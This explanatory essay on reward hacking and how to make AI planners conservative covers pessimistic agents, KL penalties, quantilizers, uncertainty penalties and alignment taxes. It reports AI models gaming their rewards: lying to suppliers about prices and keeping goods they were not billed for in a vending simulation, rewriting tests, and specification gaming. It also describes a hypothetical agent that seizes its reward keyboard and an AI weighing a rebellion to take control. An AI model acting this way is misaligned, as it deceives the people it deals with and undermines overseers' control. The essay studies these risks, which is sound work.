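# Precaution and expected value in deciding how conservative an AI planner should be

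## Reward hacking, conservative planning and the choice to be made

An AI planner is a computer system that chooses what to do by predicting the results of its possible actions and picking the course that scores best on some measure of success. Route-finding software is a simple planner. A language model that runs a small business by email, deciding each day what to order and at what price, is a planner in a looser sense. A planner's policy is the complete rule that determines what it does in each situation it may meet. A planner that is very good at raising a flawed measure of success can do harm, and its designers can reduce the danger by holding it back. How far they should hold it back is a question of decision theory as much as of engineering, because the harm they fear most is rare, severe and hard to put a probability on.

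### The proxy reward and its weak places

Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that true human preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and that qualities such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define simply in code. Designers therefore give the planner a proxy reward, a measurable score that it optimises in place of what they want. Some proxies are counts, such as dollars saved or software tests passed, and others come from people's judgements. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method for language models. Annotators compare two answers to the same question, a second model learns from many such comparisons to give higher scores to answers people are likely to prefer, and the developers then train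 the language model to raise its score.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve what the designers want, or that damage it. Examples in language models range from padding answers, because human raters favoured long ones, to rewriting the tests that check the model's work. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests comparing the planner before and after a further round of optimisation. If the proxy score has risen while an independent assessment of the work has fallen, the optimisation has gone too far. The paper warns that this comparison misses exploits that were there from the start and those that raise the score without changing the quality of the work.

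Optimising harder for a reasonable score can make a planner's behaviour worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the information that any score leaves out. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer can give a sound proof and a fabricated one the same mark. This matters little while the planner's behaviour stays close to the examples from which the designers built the score, because there a high score and good work mostly go together. Strong optimisation pushes the planner beyond those examples into unusual behaviour, where the score is a poor guide and faking the work is often easier than doing it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

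Reward hacking does not require ill intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a shared finding from a decade of earlier studies that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. The problem persists in more capable systems. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in the instructions or scoring of its tasks, and that training models to reason by reinforcement learning (rewarding them for results) substantially raised the rate.

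Designers should write a better score, but *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) reports a proof by Skalse and colleagues that limits how much this can achieve. A proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant, meaning that it ranks no behaviour above any other. (A perfect copy of the true reward would also be safe, but a designer who had one would need no proxy.) Exploits therefore exist, but a given planner may not find one, and any it finds may not be serious. A better score is still worth having, but the designer still has to decide how hard the planner should optimise it.

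### A vending machine with one score

*Vending-Bench 2* shows the mechanism in a harmless case of buying and selling. In this test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in business, a language model starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for wholesalers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and receives refund requests from customers. Under its instructions, only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A real owner would also care about things the balance does not record, such as whether the model dealt honestly with suppliers.

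In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described how three new models tried to make money. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for a soda and had been refused a price of $1.00. It then told a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. In another run, the model multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a previous distributor's prices. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been billed for. Andon Labs counted a statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's written reasoning showed deliberate invention, so faulty memory does not explain the false prices.

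The sums are small and the market is simulated. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* cautioned, about similar results from an earlier model, that a simulation does not prove how the model would behave in a live business. The models also followed their instructions exactly, which some may raise as an objection. But this makes the case a good illustration, because the instructions contained the proxy and left out the rest of what an owner would want.

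The most successful model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged about 15,500 dollars and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied. Claude Opus 5.5 lied and averaged about 9,200. So hacking was not necessary for a high score and did not guarantee one. The models also had ordinary ways left to earn more. *Vending-Bench 2*, a short description of the test by the research institute Epoch AI, repeats an estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly 63,000 dollars. But an owner who looked only at the final balances could not have told which model had lied.

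### Holding the planner back

Conservative planning is any method that gives up some proxy reward to make bad surprises less likely. A conservative planner may assume the worst about what it does not know, keep close to familiar behaviour, or ask a person before it acts. For example, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a planner against a set of plausible reward functions, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the proxy reward where it is likely to be wrong.

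Methods of this kind generally come with a dial, and the commonest one in language-model training is easy to read. Liu and colleagues describe a planner that, instead of maximising the learned score alone, maximises

learned score − τ × (distance from the reference policy).

The reference policy is familiar behaviour, human or machine, that the planner must stay close to. In language-model training it is usually the model as it was before this stage of training began. Its distance from the planner's policy is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The number τ (tau) sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. The planner chooses whatever scores highest when τ is close to zero, but as τ becomes very large it does almost exactly what the reference policy did, and the optimisation achieves very little.

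τ is a simple example of a degree of conservatism, the setting that fixes how much proxy reward a planner gives up for safety. Nothing in the formula says what τ should be. If the designers knew that proxy and purpose agreed everywhere, they would set it to zero. If they knew exactly where the two part, they could mend the score at those places and again set it to zero. They need the dial because they are in between: they know that the score fails somewhere and do not know where. Someone has to choose the setting, and a designer who never considers it has in effect chosen no caution at all. Turning the dial up costs performance, time or money, which AI researchers call the alignment tax. Turning it down leaves more room for hacks.

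### Catastrophe, expected value and ignorance

The choice is hard because some hacks might be ruinous. If every hack were like the invented soda price, the choice would be a matter of routine tuning. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that theoretical work on flawed objectives usually measures how far a planner falls short of the best possible result, which cannot separate a disappointing outcome from a disastrous one. They propose two other reference points. The first is the baseline value, which is what the designers would get if they deployed no agent. Anything below it counts as harm, but not necessarily as catastrophe, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. They therefore add a much lower point, the orthogonal value, which is roughly how good the world would be, by the designers' standards, if its condition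 had no connection with what they care about. A planner's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards the orthogonal value, because it is undoing benefits that earlier human effort had built up. They reject the worst imaginable outcome as a reference point because only a malicious agent would aim for it, whereas the usual worry about AI is a catastrophe that comes as a by-product of some other goal.

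The usual way to weigh such an outcome against everyday gains is by expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a warehouse loses 100 dollars to breakages on one day in ten, and a million dollars to fire on one day in 100,000. Breakages and fire each cost it 10 dollars a day on average, so its expected loss is 20 dollars a day. Half of that is tail risk, the part of the expected loss that comes from rare, extreme outcomes. A manager who kept careful records for three years would have about a 99 per cent chance of seeing no fire, and would then estimate the expected loss from those records alone at half its true size.

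The manager can still get the probability of fire from an insurer with records of many thousands of warehouses. The fire is therefore what the economist Frank Knight called a risk. His 1921 book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* distinguished risk, where probabilities are known or measurable, from uncertainty, where they are not. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on a colour from the first urn, even when the prize is the same. One can also assign a probability to each colour in the second urn, and a half seems the obvious choice because nothing favours either colour. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether that half deserves as much trust as the half for the first urn.

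A catastrophic hack by a new kind of planner is more like the second urn than the warehouse fire, because no insurer's table gives its probability. The expected-value formula still requires a probability, so someone must either estimate it by judgement or use a different formula.

### The purchasing agent

In an invented case, a hospital network uses an AI planner to buy everything from gloves to scanners. The planner's proxy reward is the amount it saves the network, compared with what the network would have spent without it. This reward omits much that hospitals care about, including whether the gloves are sterile and whether the drugs will last through an epidemic. Most of the hacks available to the planner are minor, on the scale of a false quote, but one is catastrophic. For example, the planner might find that a manufacturer with forged safety certificates charges less than all the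 others, and switch every hospital in the network to it before anyone notices. The total cost of treatment, lawsuits, replacement stock and harm to patients is 1,000 million dollars.

The network can run the agent at one of three settings. The unrestricted setting lets it buy anything from anyone. The moderate setting keeps it near the habits of the network's human buyers and sends unusual orders to a person. The strict setting confines it to routine orders from suppliers the network has already approved. *p* is the probability that the unrestricted agent commits the catastrophic hack in a given year.

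| Setting | Yearly earnings (million dollars) | Yearly probability of a catastrophic hack | Loss if the hack occurs (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 10 | *p* | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 8 | *p*/10 | 1,000 |
| Strict | 3 | 0 | does not arise |

In a year without a catastrophe, all three settings leave the network better off than it would be without an agent, so even Strict is merely suboptimal in Marklund and colleagues' terms. The catastrophic hack would wipe out a century of earnings at the Unrestricted setting.

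The zero for Strict is a simplification, because an approved supplier can also start forging certificates, and hospitals made ruinous purchases before they had software to help them. The example includes a perfectly safe option to show clearly how much value is given up for safety. It also assumes that Moderate cuts the danger exactly tenfold, but a real designer would have to estimate that figure as well as *p*. Finally, it puts a price on injured patients, which some people would refuse to do.

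Nobody at the network knows *p*, and the dispute is about what the network should do as a result. On one view, it should estimate *p* as well as it can from tests, comparable systems and expert opinion, then choose the setting with the highest expected value. The estimate will be rough, but the network has to pick a setting anyway, and defenders of this view see no reason to ignore what little it knows about the odds or to treat a remote danger as a likely one.

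The opposing view is that expected value is a poor guide when it multiplies a poor probability estimate by an enormous loss. If *p* could be ten times the estimate, or a tenth of it, the calculation may recommend a different setting each time, and the network's survival would depend on the least reliable number it has. People who hold this view can accept expected value for breakages and warehouse fires, but they say that catastrophe and ignorance together call for a different rule, one that puts protection against the worst outcome first. Many of them appeal to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before the harm is proven likely. Their opponents answer that excessive caution also does damage, because the network has less to spend on patients when it fails to save money.

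## How a planner is made conservative

The hospital network's Moderate and Strict settings represent real techniques, whose parameters have different effects. Before the network debates how far to adjust a parameter, it needs to know how that parameter changes the planner's behaviour and what conditions must hold for the change to protect anyone.

### Assuming the worst among the likely worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that plans against the worst case. The agent holds many world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what it would observe and what reward it would receive after any series of actions. It assigns each model a probability, which it updates as evidence arrives. Before acting, it collects models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fraction β. It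 then calculates the reward each plan would earn in each collected model and follows the plan whose lowest reward is highest. This rule is called maximin, and the agent applies it only to the most probable models.

Suppose the agent has three world-models and two plans, with rewards that run from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Agent's belief | Reward from plan A | Reward from plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
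| Likely world | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Unlikely world | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Remote world | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |

If β is 0.85, the agent considers only the likely world and picks plan A, which is worth 0.9 there, over plan B, which is worth 0.7. If β is 0.95, the agent must also consider the unlikely world. Plan A's worst case then drops to 0.6 while plan B's stays at 0.7, so the agent picks plan B. An expected-value maximiser would pick plan A in either case, since A is worth 0.858 on average and B only 0.696.

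At a β of 0.95 the agent still ignores the remote world, where plan A earns nothing. β therefore sets how improbable a disaster must be before the agent disregards it. The agent treats a disaster as certain if it occurs in an included model and ignores it if it occurs only in excluded ones. Expected value has no such cutoff, because it weights every disaster by its probability. Including every conceivable world would remove the cutoff, but Cohen and Hutter cite an experiment by Gaskett in which pessimism that extreme did more harm than good.

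The main safety result in "Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if the designers could not have described the event in advance. For any event E, the proof uses a twin of the true world-model that matches it exactly until E happens and gives zero reward from then on. Until E happens, the two models predict the same observations, so any evidence against the twin is also evidence against the true model. As long as the twin is among the models the agent considers, any action that brings about E has a worst case of zero. The agent takes another action if it finds one with a better worst case, and otherwise hands the decision to a human mentor.

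It remains to keep the twin in the collection. The models that the agent leaves out have a combined probability below 1 − β, so the twin is safely inside as long as its own probability is above 1 − β. Suppose the twin starts with a probability of one in 100,000 and β is 0.9999999, which leaves out less than one part in ten million. The twin can then drop out only if its probability falls by a factor of 100. A run of misleading evidence could do that, but a standard theorem puts the chance that a true hypothesis ever loses a factor of 100 at no more than one in 100, and the twin rises and falls with the true model. The agent therefore has at least a 99 per cent chance of never causing E first. In general,

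probability of never causing E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent gave the true world-model at the start and *c* is the twin's probability as a fraction of the true model's.

This theorem would give the 95 per cent pessimist in the example no protection against an event whose twin started with a probability of one in 100,000, because the formula gives a number far below zero. Designers can improve this by letting the mentor act for a long time before the agent takes over, which raises the probability of the true model and of its twin. They also have to assume that the agent's hypotheses include both the true world and the twin.

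The theorem applies to good and bad novelties alike. A sufficiently pessimistic purchasing agent would leave to its mentor both the first order from a forger and the first order from an excellent new supplier. The theorem also would not protect the agent against a hack that had already happened once, because the hack would have a precedent.

Cohen and Hutter offer a more informal argument about reward hacking. An operator might rate an agent by typing a number at a keyboard. The agent might then have two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the operators' satisfaction or that it depends on whatever number someone types. If only the number matters, the best plan is to seize the keyboard, and an agent that maximised expected reward would have reason to try this to find out which hypothesis is right. A pessimistic agent that kept both hypotheses in its collection would value the plan at the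 reward it earns if satisfaction matters, which is presumably very little.

### Asking a mentor

An agent this cautious would learn little by itself, so at every step it can ask a mentor, a person or a policy known to be safe, to choose the action. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world-model and one hypothesis about how the mentor behaves, according to its beliefs. It calculates the reward that the mentor's behaviour would earn in that world, and asks the mentor if this exceeds the agent's own best worst-case reward by more than a random positive amount. It also asks whenever its best worst-case reward is zero.

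In the example, suppose β is 0.95, so the figure to beat is plan B's worst case of 0.7, and suppose the agent is sure that its mentor would follow plan A. Nine times in ten, the agent draws the likely world, where plan A is worth 0.9 and exceeds that figure by 0.2. It then asks the mentor if the random amount is below 0.2, which happens one time in ten if the amount is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. In the other two worlds, plan A is worth less than 0.7, so the agent does not ask. It therefore consults the mentor about 9 per cent of the time, and each time it sees how plan A turns out.

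Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as the mentor would, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Both results describe a limit, so the hospital network could not use them to predict how many orders its staff would have to check in the first year, or how much money the agent would forgo while it learned. Nobody has found guarantees on those amounts for worlds in general, and a guarantee on total losses is impossible because a world may contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo.

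The agent may also do better than its mentor. Suppose a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 0.5. The agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, whatever β is. In more complicated worlds, Cohen and Hutter expect an agent with a β of 0.99 to use the regularities it is at least 99 per cent sure of, and they suspect that people overlook many of these.

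No one can build this agent as defined, because it has to compare plans across an enormous, possibly infinite, collection of hypotheses. The computation is feasible only when that collection is very simple. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies the worst-case idea on a workable scale, to a set of plausible reward functions, but the theorem does not automatically apply to a practical version.

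### Staying close to a reference policy

The penalty on distance from a reference policy, whose strength is τ, has a convenient mathematical consequence. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give the policy that strikes the best balance between score and divergence:

new probability of an action ∝ reference probability × e^(score/τ).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so each action's new probability is its reference probability times the exponential factor, rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. An action that the reference policy never takes keeps a probability of zero. Every other action gains or loses probability depending on its score, and τ determines how strong this effect is.

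Suppose the hospital network's human buyers would sign with the certificate forger one time in 10,000, and the forger's low prices give it a score 5 points above every honest alternative. The planner's probability of signing with the forger then depends on τ as follows.

| τ | Probability of signing with the forger |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% |

Cutting τ from 5 to 0.5 makes the bad choice about 2,500 times as likely, because the score is inside an exponential. For the same reason, a large enough error in the score can overwhelm any fixed τ.

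The Kullback–Leibler divergence is nonetheless a sensible distance to use, because it is large when the planner often does something the reference policy rarely does. Raising an action's probability from one in a million to one in ten adds about fifty times as much divergence as raising another's from 40 to 50 per cent. Total variation distance, a simpler measure, depends only on the difference in probability, so it would be almost the same for both changes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a limit on total variation would fail badly even with a perfectly trustworthy reference policy.

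Their main worry is that designers seldom have such a policy and usually have only a model trained to predict what trusted people would do. A planner can stay close to the model's predictions while departing from what those people would actually do. Suppose the human buyers would never order from an unaudited supplier, but the model gives such an order a probability of one in 1,000 because its training data were too limited to rule it out. A planner that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, since its divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the buyers is infinite because it sometimes places an order they never would.

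A capable planner can exploit this in unfamiliar situations, and Cohen and colleagues prove how little it needs to diverge from an imitator to do so. Their ideal imitator assigns probability to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, giving more to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Any hypothesis has a longer version that adds the clause "but after event E, do whatever earns the most reward". If the clause takes Δ (delta) bits of computer code, the longer version starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability of the original. As long as E has never happened, people's past behaviour provides no evidence against the clause. A planner could therefore behave normally until E and pursue the highest reward from then on, with a divergence of only about Δ bits over its lifetime. When both E and the reward are simple to describe, Δ is small, so a limit on lifetime divergence would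 have to be tight to prevent this.

More training data helps the ideal imitator surprisingly little. Each new record can take only the events it contains off the list of things that have never happened, and simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the developers of self-driving cars, who keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. Real language models are not ideal imitators, so the theorem may not describe them well. In a test with Mixtral, an open language model, Cohen and colleagues found that the model tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that further training exploited this. They called the result bad but not catastrophic. As a remedy, they propose a reference policy that asks for help when it is unsure what the trusted person would do, but its ideal form also takes too much computation to build.

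### Choosing at random from the best options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people might take, weighted by how likely they are to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction *q*, rather than looking for the single best action. It imitates the base distribution when *q* is 1 and comes to choose that distribution's highest-scoring action as *q* shrinks towards zero.

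Its safety guarantee takes two steps to derive, and Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves the first. Let *D*(*a*) be the probability of an action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a combined base probability of *q*. To make their probabilities add up to one, the quantilizer divides each by *q*, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. (An action that straddles the cut-off receives only what is left over.) No action can therefore be more than 1/*q* times as likely as before:

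*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *C*(*a*) be the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the score leaves out, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *C*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost under the base distribution.

Suppose the human buyers are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 supply plans for the year, and one of these relies on the forger and would lose them 1,000 million dollars. Their expected loss from the forger is 1 million dollars. A maximiser would always choose the forger's plan if it scored highest. A quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 picks at random from the best 100 plans, so it chooses the forger's plan at most one time in 100, and the expected loss is at most 10 million dollars. With a *q* of 0.01, the limit is 100 million. These limits hold even if the designers do not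 know which plan is bad. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe even though nobody has inspected the apples.

The bound compares the quantilizer with the human buyers, whereas the *p*/10 in the purchasing agent's table compares Moderate with Unrestricted, so a *q* of 0.1 does not by itself justify that figure. If the buyers would sign with the forger one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with a *q* of 0.1 would do so at most one time in 1,000, however high the forger scores. Under the KL penalty with a τ of 0.5, the probability of the same choice rose to 69 per cent.

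Taylor also showed that no planner can improve on this guarantee without accepting a lower expected score. *When to use quantilization* explains why. If a planner makes some action far more likely than the base distribution does, that action might carry all the hidden harm. A planner that adds a bonus for imitation to its score and then picks the action with the highest total runs this risk, because it puts all its probability on one action. If a designer limits how much more likely any action may become, a planner gets the highest expected score by raising the top actions to that limit and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

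The assumption that hidden costs are never negative means that the score may overrate an action but never underrate it. Carey shows that without this assumption, the quantilizer's guarantee weakens or disappears. If the base distribution contains some rare actions with huge hidden harms and others with huge hidden benefits, its average can look harmless, but the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. If the hidden benefit of an action can be at most *c*, there is still a guarantee, but it is weaker by 9*c* when *q* is 0.1. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. *When to use quantilization* describes this last case as the realistic one for a fully general, autonomous task, because an action's remote consequences could be very large in either direction.

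Repeated decisions weaken the protection too. A quantilizer that makes six separate choices with a *q* of 0.1 can make a particular sequence of six actions up to a million times as likely as in the base distribution. The designer can avoid this by having the quantilizer choose a whole plan at once, as in the example of the supply plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* describes a version of the quantilizer for decisions made in stages, each of which may carry an unknown penalty, and proves that a computer can find the best policy in a reasonable time.

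One way to build a quantilizer is to draw many proposals from a model trained on human behaviour and keep the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* doubts that this is worth the effort. A *q* of 0.01 requires about 100 proposals for each decision, and as *q* shrinks, the planner relies on less typical proposals, where the model is least trustworthy. A commenter replied that the quantilizer should be compared with planners that search without such a model, and that an unsafe base distribution is the greater danger. *Embedded Agency* leaves open how a designer should estimate the expected error or decide what level of risk to accept. Choosing *q* limits the planner's expected cost to a multiple of the base distribution's expected cost, which someone still has to estimate.

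### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

Instead of limiting what the planner does, designers can lower the reward of actions whose value is in doubt. They often train several reward models on the same kind of data and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. A common formula is

adjusted reward = average reward − λ × variance,

where the variance measures how widely the models' scores spread and λ (lambda) sets the price of disagreement. Another version subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The result is a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true reward will probably exceed.

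Suppose ten reward models score an order from a new supplier. Eight give it 1, and two, which detect something odd in the paperwork, give it −1. The average is 0.6 and the variance is about 0.71. All ten models score an order from a familiar supplier at 0.4. If the planner subtracts λ times the variance from the average, it chooses the new supplier when λ is zero and the familiar one when λ is above about 0.28.

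If the lower bounds are correct, a planner that picks the action with the highest lower bound will get a reward at least as high as that bound. But the bounds have to be correct for every action the planner might choose. If each bound has a 95 per cent chance of being correct, about 50 out of 1,000 actions will have bounds that are too high, and a planner that searches for high bounds will tend to pick one of those.

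The method also depends on the reward models disagreeing where they are wrong. If all ten learned from data in which a forged certificate looks the same as a real one, all ten will approve the forger and the penalty will be zero. Hahami and colleagues cite earlier work showing that groups of reward models can share such failures. They add that with five models, the typical error in the estimated variance is about 71 per cent of the true variance, so small groups measure disagreement poorly.

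### Planning against an imagined opponent

The variance treats a rare catastrophe and a moderate spread of opinion as the same kind of thing. Entropic risk is a more exact way to be pessimistic about an uncertain reward, and Hahami and colleagues derive it from a contest. The designers have a probability distribution for the reward, and an imagined opponent replaces it with a worse one. The opponent wants the average reward to be as low as possible but has to pay for every unit of divergence from the designers' distribution. If η (eta) is the price per unit, the outcome of the contest is

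robust value = −η × log(average of e^(−reward/η)).

Hahami and colleagues use η for both the opponent's penalty for departing from the designers' beliefs and the strength of the KL penalty, but they note that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. A high η in the first sense keeps the opponent close to the designers' beliefs, and the robust value approaches the ordinary average. As this η shrinks towards zero, the opponent can do almost anything, and the robust value approaches the worst reward that the designers consider possible.

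An action with a 0.99 probability of earning a reward of 1 and a 0.01 probability of earning −10 has an average reward of 0.89. If η is 10, the average of e^(−reward/10) is about 0.923, whose natural logarithm is about −0.080, so the robust value is 0.80. The opponent has raised the probability of the bad outcome from 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. If η is 1, the opponent raises it to 99.8 per cent, and the robust value is −5.40. A planner that could earn 0 by doing nothing would therefore take the action if η is 10 but refuse it if η is 1.

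Subtracting the variance divided by 2η from the mean reward gives almost the same answer when η is large, and exactly the same answer when the reward follows a bell curve. In this example, at an η of 1, this shortcut gives 0.29 and misses nearly all of the tail risk. It can also give too low a value. With the ten reward models and a λ of 3, which corresponds to an η of one sixth, the new supplier's adjusted reward is about −1.5, lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the shortcut as a default for small groups of models, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. Where extreme losses make the exponential unstable, they suggest using the lower quantiles of the reward instead.

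The contest guarantees that, whatever the true probabilities are, the true average reward is at least the robust value minus η times the divergence of the true probabilities from the designers' beliefs. Suppose η is 10 and the bad outcome has a probability of 3 per cent, not the 1 per cent the designers assumed. The guaranteed average is then about 0.67, which is also the true average. The guarantee is useful only if the designers considered the bad outcome possible. If they gave it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, and the opponent cannot use that outcome, whatever η is.

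A designer also has to match η to the units of the reward. If η were 10 million dollars for the purchasing agent, the loss of 1,000 million would be 100 times η, and the formula would multiply the probability of the catastrophic hack by e^100. The hack would then dominate the calculation at any probability above about one in 10^43.

Probability theory alone does not require this pessimism. Hahami and colleagues show that an equally standard derivation gives the same formula with both minus signs removed. Uncertainty then raises the value of an action. At a scale of 1, the example is worth 0.99, which is more than its average. The designers choose the pessimistic version because they expect the planner to seek out errors in the reward.

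### Risk aversion about an AI's own resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation, recommends something that sounds like conservative planning and uses nearly the same mathematics. It would train AI systems to value each additional dollar of their own less than the last, so that such a system would, for example, take 40 dollars for certain over an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing. The utility function it recommends is

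utility = 1 − e^(−α × wealth),

where α (alpha) sets the degree of risk aversion. For an agent that maximises the average of this utility, the sure payment worth as much as a gamble is given by the entropic formula, with the gamble's payoffs in place of the reward and 1/α in place of η.

Here, however, the exponential applies to the AI's wealth, and is meant to make a deal possible with an AI that has its own goals. Suppose such an AI has a 50 per cent chance of seizing control of everything if it rebels, and thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it. With an α of 0.01 per dollar, an offer of about 394 dollars would make it cooperate, because it values vast wealth hardly more than a few hundred dollars.

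This would not make the AI careful with other people's money. Forethought compares this to a hedge fund whose traders are cautious with their own savings but receive bonuses that encourage them to take risks with the fund's money. If the hospital network paid such an AI in proportion to the proxy reward, the AI could still switch every hospital to the forger. In a reply to a reader, Forethought also contrasted its proposal with Taylor's. An AI that values extra resources less the more it has can still maximise expected utility, whereas a quantilizer is designed not to. Forethought considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

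## What conservative planning costs

If the hospital network moves its purchasing agent from Unrestricted to Moderate, its managers will first notice a drop in reported savings, which are the agent's proxy reward. The network may also lose true performance, which here means savings that were real and did no hidden damage. Its staff will spend hours on orders the agent refers to them. The network, or the company that sells the agent, may also lose market position to a less cautious rival.

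Suppose auditors go through a year of orders at each setting and find these amounts, in millions of dollars.

| Setting | Reported savings | Savings that were not real | Staff time | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 13 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Moderate | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Strict | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The earnings are the same as before, for a year without a catastrophe. The false savings include those from cheap gloves that tore and that the network had to replace. The staff time at Moderate comes from 5,000 unusual orders, each taking a buyer two hours to check at $100 an hour.

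Moving from Unrestricted to Moderate lowers reported savings by 3.5 million dollars, but 2.5 million of that never existed. Real savings fall by only 1 million and staff time costs another million, so the move costs the network 2 million. Lost proxy reward therefore overstates the cost of caution here. It would understate the cost if the agent referred 20,000 orders to staff, because checking them would cost 4 million dollars and bring the total to 5 million.

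### The alignment tax

Most of these costs are part of the alignment tax. The EA Forum's entry *alignment tax* defines it as the additional cost of building an aligned AI (roughly, one that does what its designers want) rather than an unaligned one. The entry credits the researcher Paul Christiano with two approaches. One is to get developers to bear the tax, through persuasion or agreements between them, and the other is to reduce it through research.

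*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the tax by what the developer gives up. A performance tax is how much worse the aligned model performs than an unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to get from a pretrained model to one aligned enough to release. The hospital buyers' checking hours do not fit neatly into these categories, because they recur every year once the agent is in use.

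Most published figures concern the performance tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = score on general tests before safety training − score afterwards.

A model whose score drops from 70 to 67 has lost three points. The formula does not include how much safer the model became, so two developers can report the same tax when one of them has a much safer model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) avoids this by fixing a safety target first and then measuring how much capability the model loses in reaching it. This definition is more useful for choosing between conservative methods, because each method has a setting that can be adjusted to make its tax look small.

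The result also depends on which requests are tested. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) points out that evaluators usually measure safety on dangerous requests and usefulness on separate, harmless tasks. Those harmless tasks rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so the paper tests models on harmless requests that look sensitive. The purchasing agent would show almost no loss of usefulness at Moderate if it were tested only on routine glove orders. The loss would appear with an order that looks odd but is legitimate, such as a large purchase of opioids for a new hospice.

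Researchers disagree about whether making a model safer has to reduce its general performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that inevitably follows from safety training. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues, who trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that better safety came with larger losses of capability. Results from two datasets are weak evidence that the loss is inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, notes that studies of the tax measure different things, and concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together rather than assume a loss. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the tax could even be negative, meaning that alignment would improve performance. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical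 AI* (2026) calls this an "alignment subsidy", but treats it as an open question whether training AI systems to respect the law would produce one.

### Claims about market position

*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes competition on performance, cost and date. These closely match the three taxes. A performance tax makes a product worse than its rivals, a development tax makes it more expensive, and a time-to-deployment tax makes it late. The classification helps identify where a cautious developer might lose customers, but not how many.

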